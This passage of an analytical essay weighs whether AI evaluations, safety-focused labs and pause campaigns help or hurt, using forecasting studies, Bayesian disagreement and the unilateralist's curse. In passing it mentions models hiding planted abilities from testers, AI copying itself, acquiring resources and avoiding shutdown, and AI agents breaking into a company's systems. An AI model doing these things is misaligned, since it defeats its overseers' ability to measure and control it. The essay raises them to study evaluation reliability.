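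To know whether evaluations help or hurt, we would need to know what would have happened without them. Companies might have released models more recklessly, or more carefully because they had no test results to reassure them. Governments might have left AI alone for lack of evidence, or passed stricter laws because no company could point to its voluntary testing. Evaluators could improve every test without learning which of these would have happened.

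An AI catastrophe, the outcome everyone cares about, hasn't happened either. Suppose the chance of one is 2% a year without evaluations, and that evaluations either halve it or do nothing. The probability of three years without a catastrophe is then 97.0% if evaluations work and 94.1% if they don't. After three such years, someone who began 50% confident that evaluations work should be 50.8% confident.

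### Heart drugs and nuclear weapons

People in other fields have also disagreed about whether their work helped or hurt, and some settled the dispute. In the 1980s, cardiologists disagreed about whether to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so there was good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. In the best-known part of the trial, 63 of the 755 people taking one of two drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

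The drugs worked by the measures doctors could see in the clinic, but they were killing patients. No doctor could have learned this from experience, because a patient's survival seemed to confirm the treatment and a death could be blamed on the patient's bad heart. This was the kind of hidden failure the post describes. The trial exposed it because many patients took part, the drug was assigned at random, and enough patients died within a year to make the difference clear.

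By contrast, evidence has not settled the dispute among strategists over nuclear deterrence. Some think that large arsenals have kept the peace between great powers, and others think that the world has been lucky. The world has gone 77 years without a nuclear war since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war were 0.5%, the probability of going that long without one would be about 68%, and if it were 1%, about 46%. The entire record is thus only about one and a half times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one.

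The final outcome of AI can't be tested against a control group, because there is only one world. Nuclear deterrence has the same problem. The earlier steps can be studied more the way cardiology studies treatments, because companies test and release many models and some of the results arrive within months.

### Findings that would move a fair judge

The most useful number would be how often an evaluation changed a release decision. To measure this, a company could write down its planned release date and safeguards before each evaluation and give the plan to an auditor, who would compare it with what the company then did. Suppose 20% of plans would change if companies take the results seriously, and 5% would change for other reasons if they don't. Seeing 4 of 20 plans change would then be about 16 times as likely if companies take the results seriously, enough to raise someone's confidence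 that they do from 50% to 94%. If no plans changed, that confidence should instead fall from 50% to about 3%. We could therefore learn far more from 20 such plans about whether companies act on evaluations than we can from three years without a catastrophe about whether testing prevents one.

The auditor would have to record which way each plan changed. Delaying a release after an alarming result is evidence for evaluation work. Dropping a planned safeguard because the model passed may be evidence against it, depending on how reliable the test was. Researchers can measure reliability by planting hidden abilities in a model and seeing whether outside testers find them, and by counting the dangerous abilities that testers missed and users discovered after release. If testers found nine in ten planted abilities, even when the model was trying to hide them, there would be much less reason to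 worry about false reassurance. If they found three in ten, the people who call evaluations theatre would have a strong case, at least about companies that become less cautious when a model passes.

It is harder to measure whether voluntary testing weakens the law, but the reasons legislators give for their votes and the letters companies send them can provide evidence. If those letters regularly cited outside evaluations as a reason not to regulate the industry, and bills failed as a result, supporters of evaluation work should count that against it. Critics should likewise give it credit when a legislature requires a new safeguard because an evaluator showed that the old one didn't work.

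## Whether the disagreements have narrowed

Strategists can also move toward agreement without better evidence by talking to one another, and some have been talking for well over ten years. In theory that might have been enough, because a result in economics shows that two rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot keep disagreeing once each fully knows what the other thinks.

### Why rational people should end up agreeing

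Two people have the same *prior* if, before seeing any evidence, they would give every possibility the same probability. In a short 1976 paper called *Agreeing to Disagree*, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two such people learn different things and update correctly, and their new probabilities for some claim are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person has to know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. But neither has to reveal any evidence.

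In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how two such people could reach agreement just by taking turns announcing their probabilities. If each could have learned only a finite number of things, they will arrive at the same probability after a finite number of turns.

For example, someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Rosa and Karl each estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4. Rosa learns only whether the number is in the range 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 to 9. Karl learns only whether it is in the range 1 to 4, is in the range 5 to 8, or is 9. Each knows how the other's clues work. The number is 1, so Rosa's clue is 1 to 3 and she announces a probability of one third. Karl's clue is 1 to 4 and he announces one half. Rosa then says one third again. If her clue had been 4 to 6, she would have inferred from Karl's answer that the number was 4, and she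 would now be certain. Karl can therefore infer that her clue was 1 to 3, and he lowers his probability to one third too.

People can also agree without having learned much. Suppose Rosa sees one of two tossed coins and Karl sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins match. Both say the chance is 50%, so they agree immediately, even though they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Strategists who share only their probabilities, and not their evidence, could miss an equally obvious answer.

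*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* mentions doubts about how relevant Aumann's theorem is to real disputes, particularly because it assumes identical priors. It can also be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. This is less of a problem among strategists who have heard one another's estimates many times. If they still disagree, they probably have different priors, or some of them are not updating as the theorem requires.

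### How the same news can drive people apart

To share a prior, two strategists must agree not only on how likely a lab is to help, but also on how likely each piece of evidence would be if it helps or does harm. Suppose both give a lab a 50% chance of helping. She thinks each change to its safety policy is twice as likely if the lab helps, because careful companies revise their rules as they learn. He thinks each change is twice as likely if the lab does harm, because companies rewrite rules that get in their way. Each change then doubles her odds that the lab helps and halves his, so after three changes she is at 89% and he is at 11%. After ten, they would be at 99.9% and 0.1%.

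Neither person has made an arithmetic mistake, and beforehand both would have said they agreed about the lab. But they had different priors all along, because they disagreed about what the lab's behaviour would mean.

A little humility would not bring them together. Suppose she is only 90% sure that policy changes are a good sign, and allows a 10% chance that he is right about them. After *n* changes, her odds that the lab helps are

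(0.9 × 2ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2ⁿ).

She is at 81% after seeing three changes and 90% after ten, and she stays there however many more she sees. If he is 90% sure of the opposite reading, he ends up at 10%. Neither of them can learn from the changes which reading is correct.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved a general version of this in a 2016 paper. Earlier theorems had shown that people who see the same endless stream of evidence will eventually agree, provided they know how likely each piece of evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false. Even very slight uncertainty about those likelihoods can leave people in large, permanent disagreement, unless they consider unusual readings of the evidence extremely improbable.

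Doctors learn what a symptom means from patients whose disease later became clear. Strategists have no similar set of AI labs that everyone agrees helped or hurt, so when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, critics and supporters could both fit the news into what they already thought of the company.

### A tournament and an eight-week argument

The most careful attempts to measure whether argument brings informed people closer to agreement come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters. The median AI specialist put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute paid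 participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call the participants' continued disagreement puzzling if they were weighing the evidence as Bayesians should, but less so if they were looking for confirmation and faced little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. The participants gave more mundane explanations. One wrote that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the question. Another had wanted video calls instead of comment threads.

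In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and much more contact, in an *adversarial collaboration*, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament. The two sides argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of them attended sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

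Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report these results:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
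|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

If the two median participants had treated each other as peers and averaged their figures, both would have finished near 12.6%. The small movement that occurred owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, which conceded little to the sceptics. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

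### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two sides had failed to engage with or understand each other. They found moderate evidence against this. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, and more than half of each group said they were satisfied with their opponents. The researchers allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

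Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030, and the participants forecast how the answers to the most promising ones would change their estimates. The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The change is small partly because the estimates a person expects to hold later must average out to the one held now. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of rising to 1%. The two sides' best cruxes also differed, with the concerned participants' mostly about alignment research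 and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

The two sides' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in nearly every part of the economy. The median concerned participant saw a 40% chance of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the death of half the population, and the median sceptic saw a 30% chance. But the concerned participants expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it later. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

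Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and some may have been about definitions. One reader of the institute's summary objected to its focus on extinction, which they thought was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, so a milder definition of catastrophe would not have removed the disagreement.

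The researchers' last explanation was that the two sides had different views of the world that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast anything. This explanation seems right as far as it can be tested, but it is discouraging, because another argument with many steps will not persuade people who distrust such arguments.

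One result closely resembles the example of the two strategists and the lab. The researchers asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. One thought such growth would show that people had found a way to control very capable AI. Another thought it would leave the whole world dependent on the same technology and more exposed to its failures. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on a popular podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The split over growth is causal, so it could widen as more facts become known. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the growth question was among the most likely to push pairs from opposite sides further apart.

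### A hundred hours with Paul Christiano

Some researchers have tried to settle their differences in private. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that he had spent about 100 hours (though it could be anywhere from 50 to 200) trying to reach agreement with Paul Christiano. Christiano is more hopeful about alignment, and Soares considers him one of the field's most impressive researchers. Soares spent roughly another 105 hours on four people from Open Philanthropy, including Karnofsky.

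In 2014, Soares hoped that people could shut themselves in a room until they agreed. Over the years he tried plain argument, discussions with a facilitator, slow correspondence and live written debate, but none noticeably sped up agreement. By about 2017 he had decided that trying to convert experienced opponents was not worth the time, though he still thought such conversations could produce small shifts and that arguments could persuade people listening in. He assumes Christiano is making a mistake somewhere, and he suspects Christiano should at least consider whether Soares is the one who is stuck.

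This is only one man's recollection, and the two were mainly arguing about how hard alignment is. Soares advised researchers to pursue whatever work they think is fruitful without first resolving their disagreements, as long as that work isn't "burning the commons". That exception applies to most disputes over labs and pause campaigns, because the critics' complaint is that the other side's work endangers everyone.

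Scholars in other fields report somewhat more success in narrowing disagreements. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said their joint studies had shown when each side's theory held, but AI strategists can't run a joint study of whether founding Anthropic was a good idea.

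### What has changed people's minds

People change their minds about AI, sometimes substantially. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that Dan Hendrycks, who drafted an AI safety bill in California, put the chance of doom at 20% in 2021 and 80% in 2023. Individuals can change their views while the overall range of opinion stays as wide as before.

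In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. According to a summary of *Introducing LEAP*, the first results showed that experts expected AI to have major effects by 2040 but disagreed widely about their speed and scale. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on two occasions, nine months apart. The scale runs to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two averages fell by about half.

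This did not require either group to persuade the other, since both could see how fast AI was improving. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions that events had settled by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters did equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts did slightly better on later forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts had underestimated it by less.

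This record gives sceptics good reason to expect advanced AI sooner than they did. That should resolve part of the disagreement, because the two sides in the 2023 study differed so much about timing. The record is much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous when it arrives.

Some apparent changes of mind may instead reflect differences in who was surveyed. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the experts on the panel put it at 5%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These were different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, whereas the panel also draws on industry leaders and economists. The panel experts' figure also depends heavily on how fast AI improves.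 In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), their median for 2100 was 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

### Nobody has tracked opinions about sign

All of these studies measured how dangerous or important people think AI is. None measured whether people think safety-focused labs, pause campaigns or evaluation work do good. Estimates of the danger are a poor substitute, because two people who both put the risk at 20% can disagree completely about whether Anthropic does good. In the 2026 panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters said AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, but that question was about AI itself rather than efforts to make it safer.

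The closest thing to a repeated measure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish on machine learning. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it then had rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. This is movement towards agreement, at least about wanting more safety research. But each survey had different respondents, most of them not strategists, and someone who wants more safety research may still think that a particular lab or campaign does harm.

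The 2023 survey also asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. Respondents were nearly evenly split over whether slowing down would help or hurt, but a single survey can't show whether that split is growing or shrinking.

No published study has asked the same informed strategists twice whether any of the three efforts helps or hurts, so nobody knows whether these disagreements have narrowed. The capability limits that OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing in 2026 are one hint that they have, but companies can adopt similar language without agreeing about much. The organisers of the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders could find out fairly easily by asking the same people every year for the probability that each effort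 helps.

### What a lasting dispute adds

A strategist who has already taken her colleague's opinion into account should not change her view again just because he still holds that opinion a year later. That would count the same opinion twice. But the length of the disagreement can help her work out why they disagree. Suppose a dispute caused by a slip or a misunderstanding has a 30% chance of ending each year, while one caused by different ways of reading the evidence has a 5% chance. If she starts out thinking the two causes equally likely, then after ten years without a resolution she should be about 95% sure that they are reading the evidence differently.

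Weak evidence, a popular explanation for lasting disputes, only explains why people who began far apart have stayed far apart. Two people with the same prior and almost no evidence would agree, because both would still be close to that prior.

Even fairly strong evidence can leave sceptics and concerned participants further apart in percentage points. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned participant puts it at 25%. Both then see something that they agree is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptic rises to 1% and the concerned participant to 77%, so the gap grows from about 25 points to 76, while the concerned participant's odds remain 333 times the sceptic's. When people agree about what evidence means, the ratio of their odds never changes, and their percentages come together only when enough evidence pushes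 both close to 0% or 100%.

By this measure, the medians in the 2023 study converged more than they seemed to, with the ratio between them falling from 333 to about 208. But the concerned side was partly responding to news about regulation, so the two groups may have converged because they read the news differently rather than because they learned from each other.

Strategists could separate these explanations by writing down in advance what they would conclude from an event. Anthropic has said that it will begin training its next model in January. If its critics and supporters agree beforehand that a further delay would be a good sign, and differ only on how likely it is, they interpret the evidence the same way and will tend to agree eventually. If the critics would instead see a delay as a publicity stunt before a share sale, more events of this kind will not narrow the disagreement.

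Turnover can also make a dispute look more persistent than it is. Imagine a field with 100 strategists, 20 of whom leave each year after five years' work while 20 newcomers arrive. Half of each new group thinks that labs help. Every year, two more people in each group adopt that view, so support rises from 50% among the newest to 90% among the most experienced. An annual survey would find 70% in favour every time, and readers might conclude that nobody changes their mind, even though nearly everyone who stays ends up agreeing. Turnover can also create false agreement if people who lose an argument leave in frustration. One commenter on the 2022 tournament noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

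The oldest disputes are also an unrepresentative sample of what strategists argue about. Soares observed that established researchers already agree about most of the things they can test easily. People stop discussing questions once they settle them, so the questions they still argue about after ten years are bound to be hard. These disputes therefore don't show that strategists are generally bad at learning from one another.

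If a dispute has lasted through all this and is still about how to read the evidence, that is a better reason to hold a range of probabilities than to settle on 50%. In the example of the policy changes, one reading leads to 90% and another to 10%. No available evidence can check either reading, and nothing in the example gives a reason to choose the midpoint.

### What agreement would be worth

If strategists did converge, how they converged would matter. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants would mostly take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had emerged. That inference is sensible for one person but misleading when everyone makes it. Suppose ten strategists each decide to halve their estimate of the risk if three of the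 others do. Three of them read the same persuasive essay and halve theirs, and the other seven follow. A survey would then show that all ten had become less worried, because of a single essay that seven of them might never have read.

Agreement between AI models has a similar weakness. The institute now publishes forecasts from four leading models. In September 2026, their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% for the human experts, and the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Even identical forecasts would not be independent evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same writing, including years of argument by the people whose opinions the forecasts would appear to confirm.

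People can also overestimate how much others agree with them. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. A strategist who assumes most colleagues privately share her view will feel little need to find out why some don't.

Evidence that the disagreements have narrowed would be much more convincing if people named in private the discovery that would change their minds, and then changed them when it came. In 2023, the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. AI agents have since broken into an outside company's systems, so it would be worth asking the same 11 people again.

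## How to act while the sign is disputed

Donors, job seekers and campaigners have to decide what to do long before strategists agree about which efforts help. It isn't enough for each of them to decide carefully, because when many groups can act on their own judgement, a harmful project goes ahead as soon as one group thinks it is a good idea.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five groups could each launch the same project, which would in fact do harm. Each judges the project independently and has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that somebody launches it is 67%. With 20 groups, it would be 99%. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If each of *N* groups has a chance *p* of making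 the mistake, the probability of a launch is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The groups need not be selfish or unusually optimistic. Even if their average estimate is accurate, the group with the most hopeful estimate decides what happens. Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

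Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly expecting a few to do little harm, and they became a major pest. In AI, one group can likewise found a frontier lab or publish a dangerous technique regardless of what everyone else thinks. Funding carries a similar risk. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that it is becoming awkward for one or a few very large funders to cover everything, partly because of conflicts of interest. More donors would help with that, but each one also gives projects the others rejected another chance at funding.

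Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that the groups share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree afterwards. They also suggest that each group ask what the project would be worth if its own estimate were the most favourable. In one of their models, the true values of projects and the errors in the estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If only one group could act, it should go ahead on any positive estimate. If two could, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

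The third remedy is to accept the group's decision even if you disagree with it. "The Unilateralist's Curse" summarizes this as "comply in action, defy in thought". The decision could come from existing law or from a vote. If a vote is impossible, each member can act only when it thinks most of the others would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action.

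The voting rule makes a large difference. Suppose each of the five groups also has a 20% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one:

| Rule | Chance of launching a harmful project | Chance of launching a good project |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may launch it | 67% | over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must approve | 6% | 94% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 33% |

If every group has a veto, almost all harmful projects are blocked, but so are two-thirds of the good ones. "The Unilateralist's Curse" treats this as the same curse in reverse, and its examples include treaties that take effect only after every signatory has ratified them. Any major country could likewise block a pause that needs the consent of them all, so people who favour caution have no general reason to favour vetoes.

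It is also hard to say who should vote. A poll of the companies able to train a frontier model would leave out everyone who never started such a company because they thought it too dangerous. The paper raises this problem and the opposite one, whether to include a group that will go ahead however the vote turns out.

Critics also appeal to history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did much good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that loyalty, funding and fear of punishment already make people conform too much. Bostrom and his coauthors discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. They caution that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, but allow that the curse may have done good overall by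 offsetting excessive deference.

Whether people should conform more depends on the pressures they already face. Prominent AI founders can raise enormous sums even when many strategists think their companies will do harm, so they would benefit from more restraint. An employee who wants to reveal a danger risks losing their career and perhaps being sued, and probably needs encouragement. A commenter on the critical essay suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would keep opinions independent and still stop the most optimistic group from deciding for everyone.

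### Whether more projects are safer than one

Karnofsky expects better odds from doubling all safety work than from any single project, because when you increase your sample size, "your noise goes down".

Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 49% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. The expected total for 100 independent projects is +2, but the standard deviation is about 10, so the chance that the total is positive is only about 54%. For 10,000 projects the expected total is +200 and the standard deviation is about 100, so the chance rises to 98%.

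This works only if the projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same picture of how AI will develop, and that picture is equally likely to be right or wrong. If each project has a 60% chance of helping when the picture is right and a 42% chance when it is wrong, any one project still has a 51% chance overall.

| Number of projects | Chance of a positive total if projects are independent | Chance if they rely on the same picture |
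|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 54% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% |

The expected total for 10,000 projects is +200 in both columns, but in the last column it is the average of a gain of 2,000 if the picture is right and a loss of 1,600 if it is wrong. A thousand more projects of the same kind would increase both the possible gain and the possible loss, and the outcome would still depend on whether the picture is right. Strategists share many of their sources, so the field is probably somewhere between the two columns.

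The calculation also gives every project equal stakes. Adding one project with the same odds but a thousand times the stakes of each of the 10,000 independent ones lowers the chance of a positive total from 98% to 51%, because that project decides the outcome. Anyone who thinks OpenAI's early work brought the AI race forward by years may believe something like this has already happened.

Karnofsky assumed that some projects would be unrelated and that others would work against each other. He also warned that someone who set out to double the field could do so counterproductively. His argument therefore supports expanding the field through varied projects much more than doubling whatever is most popular now. It offers little reassurance to someone with a single project, because it doesn't change the odds that the project helps or hurts.

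### Paying for both sides

Karnofsky said that nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI, whatever you are trying to do, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite". Opposing projects make their combined effect less variable, but they can also waste everybody's money.

Suppose one donor plans to spend $1 million supporting a lab's preferred law and another plans to spend the same amount opposing it. Each values $1 million for their own side at +10 and $1 million for the other side at −10. If the two campaigns cancel out, both donors end up with zero. If both also value pandemic prevention at +4 per million, they can agree to give it the whole $2 million instead, and each gains 8.

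Toby Ord calls such exchanges *moral trade*. His 2015 paper "Moral Trade" describes a man who cares mainly about global poverty and agrees to stop eating meat if a vegetarian gives money to a poverty charity. Strategists may disagree about facts more than about morals, but they can still trade. If the effects of their spending would have cancelled out, they lose nothing by redirecting the money, whichever of them is right about the law.

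A stronger side has less reason to agree to a trade. If the opponent's million would undo only a tenth of the first donor's work, she expects +9 from fighting and +8 from trading. Each side must also trust that the other will keep the bargain and would have spent the money without it. Otherwise someone with no interest in the law could threaten to campaign against it to win a concession.

A single funder may have a similar conflict within its own budget. While Karnofsky was there, Open Philanthropy practised *worldview diversification*, dividing its money among causes favoured by several plausible sets of beliefs and values instead of giving it all to those favoured by the most plausible set. This makes sense when a programme's first few million dollars do more good than its last few. Suppose a funder with $10 million finds two worldviews equally plausible. Under each worldview, a different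 programme is useful and the other is useless. Suppose also that the good a useful programme does equals the square root of its budget in millions of dollars. Giving everything to one programme has an expected value of 0.5 × √10, about 1.6. Splitting the money equally achieves √5, about 2.2, whichever worldview is right.

If each camp instead considers the other's programme as harmful as its own is beneficial, splitting the money guarantees a total of zero. A funder who was 60% sure that one camp was right would do better to back it alone, with an expected value of about +0.6. Diversification therefore suits a funder choosing between AI and global health much better than one choosing between a lab and a campaign to close it. The second funder could look for the best projects in each camp that the other camp considers harmless.

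### Learning more and keeping options open

A strategist can also pay to find out whether an effort helps. The *value of information* is how much better she can expect to do if she learns something before choosing. Suppose an effort is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, so that backing it blindly has an expected value of zero. A study gives the right answer 70% of the time. If she backs the effort only after a favourable result, she can expect

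0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = +20.

The study is therefore worth up to 20 units to her. If it were right only 51% of the time, it would be worth 1.

Research does little to help people decide how to act unless it can show whether their efforts help or hurt, so it should start with things people can observe, such as whether companies change their plans after an evaluation. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people often discover considerations that reverse their conclusions. Methods that work well there might be more trustworthy for AI.

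Waiting can also reduce what the effort achieves. If it can do only half as much good or harm by the time the study ends, she can still expect +10, which is better than backing it without the study. But if she starts out 60% sure that it helps, acting now has an expected value of +20, while waiting for the study and then acting at half scale has an expected value of only +15, so she should go ahead. In a field where models improve every few months, this is a serious objection to always asking for more research.

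Another response is to prefer reversible steps, such as one-year grants or laws that expire. This limits the damage from a mistake, provided someone notices it. Bostrom and his coauthors point out that undoing a bad initiative uses resources, and that some harm may occur before anyone sees it. For example, closing a lab would not recover the years its rivals had spent racing against it.

Giving other people more options is even riskier. Wiblin suggested developing some policies to centralise power over AI and others to spread it out, so that governments could choose whichever suited the larger threat. Karnofsky replied that option value is "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A company that keeps its own options open can expect to use them for its own goals, but nobody knows who will be in power when a government uses the options it was given.

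Suppose a law would let officials shut down any data centre. If they have a 60% chance of using this power to do 50 units of good and a 40% chance of using it to do 100 units of harm, the law has an expected value of −10. If the chance of good use were 70%, the expected value would be +5. Karnofsky's doubt is a good reason to estimate how governments would behave, but it doesn't show that they should have fewer powers, because being unable to shut down a data centre in an emergency could also be disastrous.

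### Nearer goals and bracketing

A strategist can also choose a smaller goal. Karnofsky said that people who want a small but robustly positive impact should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty. Within AI, a strategist could try to stop current models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and she would learn fairly soon whether her safeguard worked. But achieving a near-term goal may not serve the long-term one, just as the heart drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients. And if she still cares about the distant future, she needs to justify leaving it out of her decision.

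*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) argues that you should *bracket*, or set aside, the effects you are clueless about and choose on the basis of the rest. It illustrates this with Mogensen's choice between funding malaria nets and funding wishes for sick children. Suppose the nets do 10 units of good for one child and the wish does 1 unit for another. Future people gain 50 units if resources last but lose 100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30% after funding a wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% after funding nets, because saving lives may increase the population. The total expected value of the wish is then 6, while that of the nets lies anywhere from −60 to +15, so you can't tell which is better overall. If you set aside the effects on future people, the nets are better because they do 10 units of good and the wish does 1.

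The authors think this favours near-term causes over attempts to shape the far future. They admit that their method may fail to recommend gathering information even when doing so seems obviously worthwhile.

The main objection is that people can choose what to set aside. DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, had earlier noted that he could be just as confident that a donation makes some vast and happy future less likely, and could then set aside everything else, including the children. In the pseudonymous essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Impartial Partially (2026) answers that the units should be individual people. You consider everything an action might do to one person, and set that person aside unless the result is clearly better or worse for them.

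This is less arbitrary, but it can give odd results. In an example from the bracketing paper, one option always produces 11 units of total welfare and another always produces 20. One person is certainly 1 unit better off with the first option, and it is unclear which option is better for each of the other two. If you set those two aside, you choose 11 over 20. Kollin and colleagues prefer a version that looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here that is all three people together, so the second option wins. *Impartial Partially* accepts the odd result, arguing that only one of the three people has a reason to object to either choice. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another critical essay, calls this whole family of proposals ad hoc.

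Bracketing is harder to apply to AI than to malaria nets. A lab's products may help patients now, but a catastrophe could kill the same patients within a decade. If it is unclear whether the lab makes their lives better overall, a strategist who brackets person by person has to set them aside too. Doing this for everyone would leave nobody to base a decision on.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

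Doing nothing in response to these objections always scores zero, because the scale measures change from the default outcome. If the world is heading for catastrophe, that default is terrible.

It is also not always clear what counts as doing nothing. A donor who has funded a lab's critics for five years could describe either renewing the grant or letting it lapse as leaving things alone. If the grant has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing harm, ending it has a 55% chance of losing a benefit and a 45% chance of preventing a harm. Declining a job at a lab may leave it to a less careful applicant, and if every cautious person stays out of a debate, less cautious people will decide it.

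Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which can be a moral reason to hold back. Someone who gives double weight to the harm she causes, and faces equal potential gains and losses, should act only if the chance of helping is above two-thirds. That threshold would rule out nearly everything Wiblin and Karnofsky discussed. The position is defensible, but it means leaving good projects undone.

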